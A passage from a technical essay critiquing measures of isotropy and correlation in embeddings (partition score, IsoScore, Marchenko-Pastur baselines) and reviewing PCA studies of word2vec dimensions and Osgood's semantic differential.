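where the sum runs over all the vectors x. The score is the smallest value of Z divided by the largest, so it is 1 if Z is the same in every direction. Checking every direction is impossible, so researchers usually check only the eigenvectors of the table of products XᵀX, where X has one embedding per row. For normally distributed vectors with mean 0, the score is close to exp((λₙ − λ₁)/2), where the eigenvalues now come from the covariance matrix. With eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4 it is 0.55. If we double the length of every vector, the eigenvalues become 6.4 and 1.6 and the score drops to 0.09, although the correlations haven't changed. A non-zero mean also changes the score.

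Rudman and colleagues report another fault, that the partition score changes when the data are rotated. In their two-coordinate test, a 120-degree rotation raised it from 0.45 to 0.67. In theory the score should stay at about 0.45, because the eigenvectors rotate with the data. Reading the eigenvectors from the rows of the computed matrix instead of its columns would give 0.67, so this result may be due to a programming error. The score's dependence on length and on the mean, however, follows from the formula.

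Researchers still use the partition score. In *SemPA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models to produce better sentence embeddings, and the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 for LLaMA2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.53 for LLaMA3-8B. They take this as a sign of a more isotropic space, but a smaller mean, shorter vectors or more equal variances could each produce such a rise. If the embeddings all have length 1 and a mean of zero, the score cannot fall below about 0.65, even if all the variation lies along one line. So if Chen and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to length 1, as is common, a non-zero mean must at least partly explain the low scores.

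Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore as a replacement. It runs PCA, rescales the list of variances to a standard length and measures how far the list is from one in which all the variances are equal. A final step converts this distance into a number from 0 to 1. The formula looks complicated, but working through the algebra reduces it to

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio of the covariance matrix. IsoScore is therefore the participation ratio on a different scale. It doesn't depend on the mean or on the overall length of the vectors. For the two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, it was 0.216.

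Even so, a low IsoScore doesn't prove that coordinates are correlated. Rudman and colleagues also computed it after rotating the same data to their principal components. This made the correlation zero by construction, but IsoScore was still 0.216 because the two variances were unequal. Outlier coordinates can lower the score much further. If 767 uncorrelated coordinates have variance 1 and one more has variance 1,000, the participation ratio is about 3 out of 768 and IsoScore is 0.003. Rudman and colleagues found values below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. The variance in these models is therefore very uneven, but the unevenness could come from correlation, from a few coordinates with large variances, or from both. Standardising the coordinates first would separate the two causes.

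| Measure | Changes with correlation | Changes with unequal variances | Changes with a non-zero mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of correlations | Yes | No | No |
| Eigenvalues of the correlation matrix | Yes | No | No |
| Average cosine | Not if the vectors are centred and symmetric | Not if the vectors are centred and symmetric | Yes |
| Partition score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IsoScore | Yes | Yes | No |

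### What unrelated coordinates look like in a finite sample

In real data, chance produces small correlations even between unrelated coordinates. With N words, the measured correlation between two such coordinates typically differs from 0 by about 1/√N, which is 0.009 for 12,344 words. Some of the 44,850 pairs of coordinates will have correlations much further from 0, and the largest will probably be near 0.04. PCA finds the directions in which these chance correlations add up, so the eigenvalues spread out around 1 even though the coordinates are unrelated.

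Shuffling the data is one way to measure this effect. In *The principals of meaning*, Hollis and Westbury (2016) studied 12,344 of Google's 300-coordinate word2vec vectors. They randomly reordered the 300 values within each word's vector, which breaks the link between a value and its coordinate, and then ran PCA. Each of the 100 sets they shuffled this way needed 280 components to explain 95 percent of the variance. The real vectors needed 254, which should be compared with 280 rather than 285 or 300.

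Shuffling the values within each word's vector can leave a slight correlation between all the coordinates, because words with mostly positive or mostly negative values still have them after shuffling. Shuffling each coordinate's values across words avoids this, but doesn't preserve the length of each word's vector.

Random-matrix theory gives the baseline without any shuffling. The Marchenko-Pastur law, from 1967, describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix when the coordinates are unrelated. As *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) sets it out, the result depends only on the variance of the coordinates and on the ratio γ = n/N of coordinates to samples. For coordinates with variance 1 and γ below 1, the eigenvalues lie between

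λ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = (1 + √γ)²

and their density between these limits is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ)

The law is exact only in the limit where n and N grow while γ stays fixed, but it is accurate for tables of this size.

For 300 coordinates and 12,344 words, γ is 0.0243 and its square root is 0.156. The eigenvalues should therefore lie between 0.844² = 0.71 and 1.156² = 1.34, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest should be about 1.9 instead of 1. The law also explains the figure of 280. Under this density, the 20 smallest eigenvalues average about 0.75, so together they account for 15 of the 300 units of variance, or 5 percent, and the other 280 components account for the remaining 95 percent. If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.05, the count in a sample of this size would be about 279, so this measure would barely detect the correlation.

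The baseline changes a good deal with the number of words, as the same calculation for 300 unrelated coordinates shows:

| Words | Range of eigenvalues | Eigenvalue ratio | Participation ratio | Components for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 34 | 200 | About 233 |
| 3,000 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 3.7 | 273 | About 273 |
| 12,344 | 0.71 to 1.34 | 1.9 | 293 | About 280 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 to 1.11 | 1.2 | 299 | About 284 |

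An eigenvalue ratio of 17 would be strong evidence of correlation with 12,344 words, but with 600 words it would be lower than chance.

Comparing eigenvalues with the Marchenko-Pastur range can also reveal correlations too small to detect individually. According to *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), an eigenvalue separates from the rest once the true variance in its direction exceeds a threshold. For noise with variance 1, the threshold is 1 + √γ, or 1.16 in the word2vec example. Suppose every pair of coordinates has a true correlation of 0.001. No single correlation that small could be distinguished from chance fluctuations of 0.009. But the shared direction would have a true variance of about 1.3, and its measured eigenvalue would be about 1.40, just above the range's upper limit of 1.34.

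*How Does Attention Help?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for GPT-2's table of static embeddings, which has 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates. Roughly 10 to 30 eigenvalues are clearly larger than the rest. The others, which the paper treats as noise, closely follow a theoretical curve. However, the curve comes from a generalised version of the law that allows for correlated coordinates, and it uses a covariance matrix estimated from the same table. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the remaining variation is uncorrelated. The plain law would be a stricter test. For a standardised table of this size, it puts the eigenvalues of unrelated coordinates between 0.77 and 1.26.

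*EigenTrack* (2025) computes how far the eigenvalues of a language model's internal vectors depart from the plain law, and uses this to help detect hallucinations.

The participation ratio and IsoScore need large samples too. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the bias. If P is the number of texts and Q the number of coordinates sampled from some larger set, then on average

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

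When we have all the coordinates of an embedding, the term 1/Q drops out. The measured value then cannot be much larger than the number of texts, however evenly the embeddings are really spread. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator that removes most of this bias.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the same problem with IsoScore. They drew samples from an artificial distribution with 768 coordinates and a true IsoScore of 0.86. The measured score was far too low unless the sample had many more than 768 points. Chun and colleagues' rule predicts about 0.44 for 700 points and about 0.04 for 32. Rudman and Eickhoff fixed this by blending each small sample's covariance matrix with one from 75,000 other points. They warn that the problem affects nearly all earlier work on isotropy.

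### An eigenvalue ratio during training

In *The Back Propagation of the Wave Network*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) trained their Wave Network and a one-layer transformer to sort news articles by topic. The Wave Network describes each token by a magnitude, which depends on the whole text, and a phase, which relates the token to that text. Both networks add a classification token to the start of each text and predict the topic from that token's 768-coordinate vector. After each batch of 32 articles, they computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues for this token's embeddings and took their ratio. They interpret a low ratio as a sign that the coordinates are independent.

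| | Wave Network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Rises from 0.4 to between 0.8 and 1.6 | 0.1 to 1.25 |
| End of training | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.08 to 0.2 |
| Peak of the smoothed distribution | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| End of its upper tail | 1.85 | 1.32 |

Zhang and Sheng conclude from the final range of 0.08 to 0.2 that the transformer's coordinates have become largely independent, with minimal linear correlation left. They also conclude that these coordinates are more independent than the Wave Network's.

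The numbers don't fit this interpretation. The ratio of a covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest can't be below 1, which rules out 0.08, and the inverse ratio can't be above 1, which rules out 1.6. The tail values of 1.85 and 1.32 might come from smoothing, which can stretch a distribution's tail beyond the actual data, but smoothing wouldn't explain 1.6 and 1.25, which come from the batch-by-batch record. Zhang and Sheng describe the ratio at one point as maximum to minimum and elsewhere don't specify the order. The order matters because if the smallest eigenvalue is the numerator, a fall to 0.08 means that the variance has become less even, the opposite of their conclusion.

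The batch size causes a separate problem because 32 vectors can differ from their average in at most 31 directions, so at least 737 of the 768 eigenvalues must be 0. The ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest is then 0, and the inverse ratio is undefined. With γ = 768/32 = 24, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives nearly the same share of eigenvalues at exactly 0, 1 − 1/24 or 96 percent, whether or not the coordinates are correlated.

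Zhang and Sheng may have left out the zeros or used some other matrix. For 32 vectors with unrelated coordinates of equal variance, the largest nonzero eigenvalue would be roughly 2.3 times the smallest, giving a smallest-to-largest ratio of about 0.44. If the transformer's final values of 0.08 to 0.2 are also smallest-to-largest ratios, they would suggest more uneven variance than chance. That would be plausible, since a network that learns to separate four news topics tends to pull the classification vectors into four groups, and the differences between the groups then dominate the variance. A logarithm of the largest-to-smallest ratio could also produce every value in the table, and low values would then mean an even spread. But Zhang and Sheng don't mention a logarithm, and the final range would imply eigenvalues more equal than those of 32 random vectors.

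Zhang and Sheng support their explanation with the figure of 280 components, which they attribute to "our analysis of chance models". The figure matches Hollis and Westbury's result for 300 coordinates and 12,344 words. It doesn't apply to 768 coordinates and 32 texts, where 31 components always account for all of the variance.

The experiment shows that some quantity, apparently computed in the same way for both networks, settled at a lower level in the transformer. It can't show whether the coordinates of either network are correlated, or which network has the stronger correlations. Besides differing in design, the networks started from different token embeddings, with the transformer using BERT's trained ones and the Wave Network using random ones. Even a correctly measured ratio would test only for linear relations, and the absence of those wouldn't establish the independence that Zhang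 and Sheng claim.

A better test would be easy to run on the same data. Passing all 96,000 training articles through the trained network would give 125 vectors for each coordinate. If the coordinates were standardised and unrelated, the largest eigenvalue should then be about 1.4 times the smallest. A much higher ratio would be evidence of correlation, and a histogram of the correlations would help show whether it came from a few coordinates that nearly duplicate others or from variation that many coordinates share.

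## What does principal component analysis find in word embeddings?

Hollis and Westbury arrived at their figures of 254 and 280 components while trying to find out what word2vec's coordinates stand for. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had people rate words on scales such as "good/bad" and "dirty/clean", and found that a few broad dimensions accounted for much of the variation in the ratings. Hollis and Westbury wanted to know whether vectors learned from news text alone contain similar dimensions.

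Hollis and Westbury looked for eight properties in the vectors of 12,344 words, first in the 300 coordinates and then in the principal components. Psychologists have measured these properties for thousands of English words. Three are modern versions of Osgood's dimensions: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how exciting or calming) and dominance (how much it suggests being in control). The others are concreteness, the age at which people learn the word, the logarithm of its frequency, its length, and its number of orthographic neighbours (words that differ from it by one letter).

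### How far the coordinates overlap

When every coordinate was standardised, the real vectors needed 254 components to account for 95 percent of the variance, while the shuffled vectors needed 280. Hollis and Westbury concluded that the vectors store meaning in "a highly nonredundant form", but that the coordinates are not entirely orthogonal.

Both conclusions are reasonable. The last 46 components account for 5 percent of the variance, or 15 units out of 300, so their average variance is 0.33. If the coordinates were unrelated, no component should fall much below 0.71 with this many words. Some combinations of coordinates therefore vary much less than they would by chance, so some coordinates are partly predictable from others. But the overlap is far from complete, because if the 300 coordinates were linear combinations of only 100 underlying quantities, 100 components would account for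 all of the variance. Needing 254 components to reach 95 percent is closer to what we would get from 150 separate pairs of coordinates with a correlation of a little over 0.6 within each pair.

The 95 percent cut-off makes the overlap look smaller than other measures do. *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (Raunak, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) divided the components of three sets of 300-coordinate vectors into the top, middle and bottom hundred. For word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the top hundred held 62.8 percent of the variance, the middle hundred 22.1 percent and the bottom hundred 15.1 percent. Unrelated coordinates with equal variances would put about a third in each group. These shares look much less even than "254 out of 280", but the two results are compatible, because reaching 95 percent can take as many as 267 components when the bottom hundred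 hold 15.1 percent. The paper doesn't mention standardising the coordinates, so unequal variances may explain part of the imbalance.

A lower cut-off would detect different correlations. In the earlier example, where every pair of 300 coordinates has a correlation of 0.05, the 95 percent count is the same as for uncorrelated coordinates, but reaching 50 percent of the variance takes 143 components instead of 150.

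The count also depends on which words go into the analysis. Hollis and Westbury's ratings mostly cover dictionary forms, so their sample has few names or inflected verbs. If two coordinates both separated place names from other words but were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate in a sample with many place names but not in one without any.

The number of words also affects the results of PCA, because chance correlations grow as the sample shrinks. This is a particular concern with short texts. *Lexical meaning is lower dimensional in psychosis*, for example, ran PCA separately on the word vectors of each speech sample and used the number of components needed as a measure of the speaker's language. A sample of 60 different words can never need more than 59 components, so comparisons between speakers have to account for the number of words.

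Standardisation is a third choice that affects the result. It stops coordinates with a large spread from dominating, but it also makes the count depend slightly on the original axes. Rotating the raw vectors doesn't change the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, but standardising the coordinates after a rotation can give different eigenvalues from standardising them before it. A new word2vec run might therefore give a somewhat different count even if the words had the same positions relative to one another.

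### Coordinate 80 and concreteness

Eight properties and 300 coordinates make 2,400 correlations, so Hollis and Westbury used a strict significance level of 0.05/2,400, or about 0.00002. Even so, most coordinates passed for most properties:

| Property | Coordinates with a reliable correlation | Components with a reliable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 208 | 38 |
| Arousal | 175 | 37 |
| Dominance | 187 | 35 |
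| Concreteness | 238 | 23 |
| Age of acquisition | 181 | 73 |
| Log frequency | 149 | 99 |
| Orthographic neighbours | 147 | 37 |
| Word length | 155 | 40 |

With 12,344 words, a correlation of only about 0.04 counts as reliable, although it accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variance. A coordinate can therefore correlate reliably with valence and still be almost useless for predicting how pleasant a word is.

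The shuffled vectors give another reason to ignore correlations of this size. One shuffled coordinate and four components of a shuffled set passed the test for concreteness, with correlations of up to 0.047. At the significance level used, a false positive should occur in only about one run in twenty. Perhaps the average and spread of each word's values, which this kind of shuffling preserves, still carry some information about concreteness.

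Hollis and Westbury labelled a coordinate with a property only if the property correlated more strongly with that coordinate than with any other, and the coordinate correlated more strongly with that property than with the other seven. Only coordinate 80 met both conditions. Its correlation with concreteness was 0.39, which accounts for 15 percent of the variance in the concreteness ratings. Five other coordinates had correlations with concreteness between 0.31 and 0.35, and Hollis and Westbury concluded that the raw coordinates are not organised by any of the properties they tested.

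A rough calculation supports them. If concreteness were a random direction relative to the axes, its correlations with the 300 coordinates would approximately follow a normal distribution around 0. For 238 of them to pass the threshold, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.15. The largest of 300 values from that distribution would typically be about 0.45, and the sixth largest about 0.34. The actual figures were 0.39 and 0.31. Coordinate 80 therefore looks like whichever of 300 arbitrary mixtures happened to correlate most with concreteness, rather than a coordinate dedicated to it.

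The same correlations show, without PCA, that the coordinates are correlated with each other. If they weren't, the squares of their correlations with concreteness would add up to the share of the variance in concreteness that all 300 explain together, which can't exceed 1. The six largest squares add up to 0.68. The squares of the other 232 reliable correlations add at least 0.34, even if each correlation barely met the threshold for reliability, so the total is above 1, and probably far above it.

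### What the leading components track

PCA concentrated the properties in far fewer places. The number of reliable correlations with concreteness fell from 238 coordinates to 23 components, and the best single correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Five of the first seven components earned labels:

| Component | Label | Correlation | Shared variance | Words at one end | Words at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
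| 1 | Frequency | 0.42 | 18% | implement, evaluate, finalize | cherub, puss, hussy |
| 2 | Concreteness | 0.64 | 41% | cynical, pathetic, arrogant | rotor, compressor, duct |
| 4 | Specificity | 0.43 | 18% | intracranial, temporal, physiological | clobber, grab, hang |
| 5 | Valence | 0.50 | 25% | picturesque, splendid, magnificent | harmful, rectal, sphincter |
| 7 | Dominance | 0.38 | 14% | barren, hellish, desolate | communicator, articulate, compliment |

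The specificity label is less well supported than the others. Component 4 correlated about equally with age of acquisition (0.36) and word length (0.35), so it failed the original test. Hollis and Westbury then reasoned that long words learned late in life tend to have specific meanings, so they multiplied the two measures and found that the product correlated more strongly with the component. They chose this measure after seeing the results, and nobody had rated the words for specificity.

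No component was labeled as arousal. Component 2 correlated most strongly with arousal, at 0.27, but fitted concreteness much better. The correlations with arousal may be low partly because arousal ratings are noisy. When researchers split the raters into two groups and compared their average ratings, the reliability was 0.69 for arousal, compared with 0.91 for valence and 0.77 for dominance.

No property was confined to one component. Concreteness correlated at 0.64 with component 2, 0.39 with component 1 and 0.28 with component 4. Because principal components are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations add up, so the three components together account for 64 percent of the variance in concreteness, compared with 41 percent for component 2 alone. A direction that combines the three would correlate at 0.80 with the concreteness ratings.

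Hollis and Westbury link this mixing to Osgood's finding that dimensions of meaning can become correlated in some contexts, such as political ones. But some mixing is unavoidable with PCA because its components are uncorrelated. If people's ratings of two properties correlate across words, two components can't both match those ratings perfectly, even if the vectors represent each property cleanly.

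The frequency label is also hard to interpret. Hollis and Westbury point out that word2vec never receives a word's frequency as an input, and they suggest that frequency is related to meaning because people discuss some topics more than others. But training updates the vectors of common words more often than those of rare words, so frequency could also affect the vectors directly. Frequency correlates reliably with 99 components, more than any other property does, and component 1 captures only a modest part of it.

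A theory of word analogies suggests why leading components might track properties of meaning. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that these attributes determine which words occur together. Analogies like "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving "queen" follow mathematically from this assumption. The theory also explains why such an analogy still works after all pairs of words involved in it are deleted from the training text. If a few attributes affect co-occurrence across much of the vocabulary, they should produce directions of high variance, which PCA is designed to find.

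A label for a principal component is also more likely than a label for a coordinate to still apply after the model is retrained. Rotating all the vectors changes every coordinate, but if the coordinates aren't standardised before the analysis, each word's score on each component stays the same, apart from arbitrary signs. The label may still stop applying, because the word2vec objective also permits changes that stretch the space, and these can alter the components.

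### Naming components from their extreme words

The words at the two ends of a component often suggest a name for it. Hollis and Westbury inspected the top and bottom five words for each of the first seven components. Component 3 separated actions such as "compress" and "glide" from people such as "servant" and "policeman", so it might be a dimension of agency. Component 6 separated "mango", "herbs" and "honey" from "throttle", "footwork" and "microphone", so it might represent whether something is edible.

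They warned against treating such names as findings, because a few words may not be typical of a component that orders more than 12,000. In their view, the extreme words can support a label that a correlation has already suggested, as with components 2, 4, 5 and 7, but are not enough to justify a new one, as with components 3 and 6.

Component 1 shows why the warning matters. It correlates with word frequency, which would be hard to guess from "finalize" and "cherub". Hollis and Westbury noticed that one end had words for the sustained use of power and the other had many words for women, and they wondered whether the component might reflect activity and potency, gender, or both.

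Even the labels that passed the correlation test describe their components only partly. The words at the abstract end of component 2 are harsh social judgements and those at the concrete end are neutral names of machine parts, so the two ends differ in emotional tone as well as concreteness. Component 5 has a correlation of 0.50 with valence, so valence explains only a quarter of its variance. At its negative end, "harmful" is followed by four anatomical terms.

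### Do the components matter to people?

Hollis and Westbury tested the components against word associations, using 56,344 pairs of words in which the first had prompted people to recall the second. For each component, they measured how well the difference between the two words' scores predicted the strength of the association. Predictions worsened almost linearly from the first component to the last. All 300 components together had a correlation of 0.30 with association strength, only slightly better than the 0.27 for cosine similarity.

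The components also predicted how quickly people recognise a word or read it aloud. Depending on the dataset, 58 to 70 components correlated reliably with these response times, and together they explained 25 to 33 percent of the variance for words that Hollis and Westbury had held back.

Much of this overlapped with the eight known properties. A model using those properties and their interactions with frequency explained 53.5 percent of the variance in one set of recognition times, and adding the components raised that to 54.3 percent. In a second set, adding them raised it from 51.0 to 53.4 percent. The smaller gain may partly reflect overfitting, because Hollis and Westbury had fitted the component weights to the same response times.

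Some of the most useful components had no clear meaning. Component 18 was one of the best predictors in all three datasets, but Hollis and Westbury could find no theme linking "aura", "excitement" and "copycat" at one end or "march", "outboard" and "axle" at the other.

*Spontaneous eye movements reflect the representational geometries of conceptual spaces* tested whether the first component of fastText vectors predicts eye movements. The researchers recorded people's eye movements while they named animals. People looked slightly further to the left when the next animal was close to the previous one on this component, and further to the right when it was far away. The average correlation was only 0.03, compared with 0.05 for differences in word frequency, so the first component may have predicted eye movements partly because it tracks frequency.

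### Larger vocabularies and new labels

Later work by Westbury and others looked for properties that the standard ratings had missed. In 2022, *Is it you you're looking for?* proposed personal relevance, measured by how often a word occurs together with "I". This measure needs no human ratings, and people recognise high-scoring words faster. It also strongly predicted words' scores on the early components.

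Westbury, Yang and Anderson (2024), in *The principal components of meaning, revisited*, returned to the 2016 study with a larger set of word vectors. Hollis and Westbury had started from existing ratings and searched for matching components. The new study started by inspecting the components, turned the patterns into measures, and then tested statistically whether these measures predicted the words' scores. Strong predictors of the early components included:

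- first-person and second-person verbs
- the personal relevance of abstract and of concrete words
- emotional terms
- names of people and places

Names and verb forms are largely missing from the word ratings used in the 2016 study, so it could hardly have found them. Their importance in the newer study suggests that the first principal components depend on the vocabulary as well as the embedding.

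Westbury and colleagues also tested their predictors on vectors trained on two other bodies of text. The predictors of what they call the lowest-magnitude components, apparently meaning the lowest-numbered ones, generalised well, including to vectors from other embedding methods. This partly answers the 2016 warning about extreme words, because the hypotheses came from inspection but were tested separately on new texts. They relate their categories to Wittgenstein's argument that social interaction grounds the meaning of language. Verbs in the first and second person fit that view, but so would any text in which people often address one another.

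### Properties that no component captures

Word vectors can encode a property without any single principal component tracking it. In *Why are human animacy judgments continuous rather than categorical?*, Westbury (2023) looked for animacy in the principal components of word2vec vectors for 150,000 words. Of the 300 components, 97 correlated with people's animacy ratings for 72 words, including 13 of the first 20 but not the first. Westbury then narrowed these down to two, components 123 and 246, which together explained 56.6 percent of the variance in the ratings.

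The model was badly overfitted. Its highest animacy scores in a dictionary of 67,717 words went to words like "disclaims", "threes" and "clientless". Westbury also modelled ratings of whether things are living, which were available for 1,196 words. Four components explained 12.5 percent of the variance in the ratings for half of the words, but the model's predictions for the other half had a correlation of −0.02 with the ratings.

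Westbury concluded that patterns of word use don't strongly encode animacy. But another of Westbury's models did much better with the same embedding. It used the cosines between each word and the words "animal", "bacteria", "insect" and "plant", and explained 26.7 percent of the variance in the first half of the words and 23.7 percent in the second. So the vectors contain information about whether something is living. This information seems to lie along directions that mix many components, so a procedure that keeps only a few components can miss it.

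Researchers can use the ratings from the start to look for such directions. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, study partial least squares, a method that finds the direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with a rating. To check that a direction isn't due to chance, they fit it on a random half of the data, use it to predict the ratings in the other half and repeat this over many random splits.

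For valence, a few of these directions together explained 60 to 63 percent of the variance in ratings not used for fitting. Component 5 of the 2016 study explained 25 percent. The vectors and samples differ, but the size of the gap suggests that a labelled principal component captures only part of the information the vectors contain about a property.

A component's significance on this test is not enough to justify giving it a label. Prediction barely improved after the second component, but the third and fourth were still significant, with p-values of about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻¹¹. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki caution that later components can improve prediction without representing separate causes. If someone rotates the components to make them easier to interpret, the test still applies to the whole set, but not to any single rotated axis.

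### Variance and usefulness

Because PCA orders components by variance, people often assume that the first ones are the most important. Raunak and colleagues tested this with their three groups of a hundred components. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, trained a simple classifier on the result, and measured accuracy on nine tasks, such as telling positive from negative reviews. Averaging their results over the nine tasks gives:

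| Vectors | Components | Share of variance | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Top 100 | 52.9% | 70.6% |
| GloVe | Middle 100 | 37.1% | 71.2% |
| GloVe | Bottom 100 | 10.0% | 68.0% |
| Word2vec | Top 100 | 62.8% | 73.3% |
| Word2vec | Middle 100 | 22.1% | 70.1% |
| Word2vec | Bottom 100 | 15.1% | 71.0% |
| FastText | Top 100 | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| FastText | Middle 100 | 16.2% | 67.1% |
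| FastText | Bottom 100 | 9.3% | 65.9% |

The groups of components differ far less in accuracy than in variance, and those with more variance aren't always more accurate. GloVe's middle hundred components beat its top hundred on six of the nine tasks. Raunak and colleagues conclude that variance is a poor guide to a component's usefulness.

The results also support a more moderate conclusion, because the top hundred components beat the bottom hundred in 25 of 27 comparisons. The raw accuracies understate the difference, since even random word vectors help a classifier recognise which words a sentence contains, and they average 66.1 percent on the same tasks. GloVe's top hundred score 4.5 points above that baseline and its bottom hundred only 2.0, while fastText's bottom hundred do no better than random vectors. Word2vec's bottom hundred, however, still score 4.9 points above the baseline,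 compared with 7.3 for its top hundred.

A component that varies little can be useful for classification even if it has little effect on measured word similarity. A classifier learns a weight for each component, so it can give a large weight to a low-variance component that separates two classes well. Cosine similarity adds up the products of the raw scores without learned weights, so components with high variance dominate the sum.

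Raunak and colleagues suspected that grammatical information in particular is spread over components of every rank. They built sentence vectors from a single component and tried to predict the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree and the sequence of its main parts. Accuracy showed no trend from the first component to the last, and on both tasks the best component was among the bottom hundred. But the differences between components were small, with standard deviations below 1 point. Single components averaged 18.4 percent on tree depth and 6.7 percent on sentence parts, while the full GloVe vectors reached 37 and 68 percent.

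Groups of a hundred components were more informative. The top hundred did better than the bottom hundred on these grammatical tasks in four of six comparisons. The bottom hundred did better in the other two, by 2.1 and 6.1 points, so grammatical information isn't confined to the leading components.

### Removing the top components

One popular way to improve word vectors is to delete their leading components. Raunak and colleagues describe the version that Mu and Viswanath introduced in 2018, which first subtracts the average vector and then removes each word's projections onto the top D components:

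v′ = v − Σ (uᵢ · v) uᵢ

Here v is the centred word vector, uᵢ is the direction of component i, and the sum runs from 1 to D.

Removing a component can change cosines a lot. Suppose two words have the scores (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) on three components. Their cosine is 0.9 because both score high on the first component. After removing it, their scores become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. If a component mostly reflects something like word frequency, removing it should bring cosines closer to similarity of meaning. This is consistent with the gains that Mu and Viswanath's method achieves on tests of word and sentence similarity.

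The method is less helpful when a classifier or translation system uses the vectors. Raunak and colleagues removed the top five components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors and repeated the nine classification tasks. Accuracy fell in 14 of 27 comparisons, rose in 11 and stayed the same in two. Most changes were smaller than 1 point, although accuracy with GloVe fell 3 points on a test of sorting questions by type. Overall, the results look more like no effect than harm.

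The translation results are clearer. Raunak and colleagues trained systems to translate Azerbaijani, Belarusian and Galician into English, starting from fastText vectors with up to four components removed. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures its overlap with human translations:

| Components removed | Azerbaijani | Belarusian | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 6.09 | 15.91 |
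| 1 | 3.19 | 6.02 | 14.81 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 5.50 | 13.88 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 5.26 | 13.27 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 4.75 | 13.24 |

Every further removal lowered the score in all three languages. Raunak and colleagues attribute the losses to missing grammatical information, but they didn't test this directly on the translation systems, and losing word meaning could also lower the scores. In Hollis and Westbury's analysis, the first five components of word2vec included those that best tracked concreteness and valence. Another embedding's components may not match these, but removing the top five will probably remove some meaning along with whatever the words have in common.

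## Why do Osgood's dimensions of meaning become correlated?

To explain why word2vec's components mix properties, Hollis and Westbury rely on Osgood's finding that normally separate dimensions can become correlated in complex contexts. The news text used to train the vectors may be such a context. But Osgood's evidence came from people's ratings, and some of the reasons ratings can become correlated don't apply to embeddings.

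### How Osgood measured meaning

Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum describe their method, the semantic differential, in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). People rate "concepts", usually nouns, on seven-point scales with opposite adjectives at the ends. The positions run from +3 to −3, and the steps away from the middle mean "slightly", "quite" and "extremely". *Interpersonal Verbs and Interpersonal Behavior* (Osgood, 1968) gives the example of rating tornados on the scale "fair/unfair", where marking the last position amounts to saying that tornados are extremely unfair.

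In one early study, 100 students rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. Averaging over the students would reduce these 100,000 ratings to a table with a row for each noun and a column for each scale. Many of the columns would be similar, because people who rate something as kind usually rate it as pleasant too. Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, finds groups of scales that rise and fall together and describes each group by a single factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, a scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

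Osgood and colleagues repeatedly found the same three large factors, including in about twenty language communities outside American English:

| Factor | Typical scales |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | good/bad, kind/cruel, pleasant/unpleasant |
| Potency | strong/weak, hard/soft, big/little |
| Activity | active/passive, quick/slow, excitable/calm |

Osgood didn't think these three factors were enough to describe meaning. "Nurse" and "sincere" have nearly the same position on all three, but we can't swap them in a sentence.

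### What it means for dimensions to rotate

Once we subtract each scale's mean, the correlation between two scales is the cosine of the angle between their columns of ratings. A correlation of 0 corresponds to 90 degrees, 0.5 to 60 degrees and 0.7 to about 46 degrees. When psychologists say that two dimensions "rotate toward each other", they mean this angle is smaller for one set of ratings than for another. The angle is measured in a space with one axis per rated concept, so it isn't the angle between two concept directions in an embedding.

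Osgood also described single scales as rotating. "Hot/cold" applies literally to fire or a river, but people can rate defeat or power on it only metaphorically. Osgood argued that they then rely on the feeling the words share, so "hot/cold" rotates toward activity, "hard/soft" toward potency and "sweet/sour" toward evaluation. This would explain why the three factors appear clearly only when people rate many varied concepts on many varied scales.

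Jorma Kuusinen's analysis of personality ratings in Finland shows how strong this pull can be. One evaluative factor accounted for 52 percent of the variance across about 60 scales. "Clean/dirty" and "rational/irrational" each had a loading of 0.92 on this factor, which puts each scale about 23 degrees from it. The two scales are therefore at most about 46 degrees apart, so their correlation is at least 0.69, even though cleanliness has little to do with reason.

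Kuusinen then removed the part of each scale that the purest evaluation, potency and activity scales could predict, and repeated the analysis on the rest. "Clean" now belonged to a factor for trustworthiness and "rational" to another for rationality, and the largest of the six factors accounted for only 19 percent of the remaining variance. Much of the original correlation between scales like these therefore came from their shared link to the three broad factors, above all to whether people thought a trait was good.

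### Political concepts and dynamism

Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum found that the three factors were correlated for political concepts, since those that people rated as good they also tended to rate as strong and active. In some other studies, potency and activity merged into a single factor, which researchers named dynamism.

The choice of concepts can produce a correlation like this by itself. Suppose people gave eight concepts the following ratings:

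| Concept | Evaluation | Potency |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | 2 | 2 |
| Horse | 1 | 1 |
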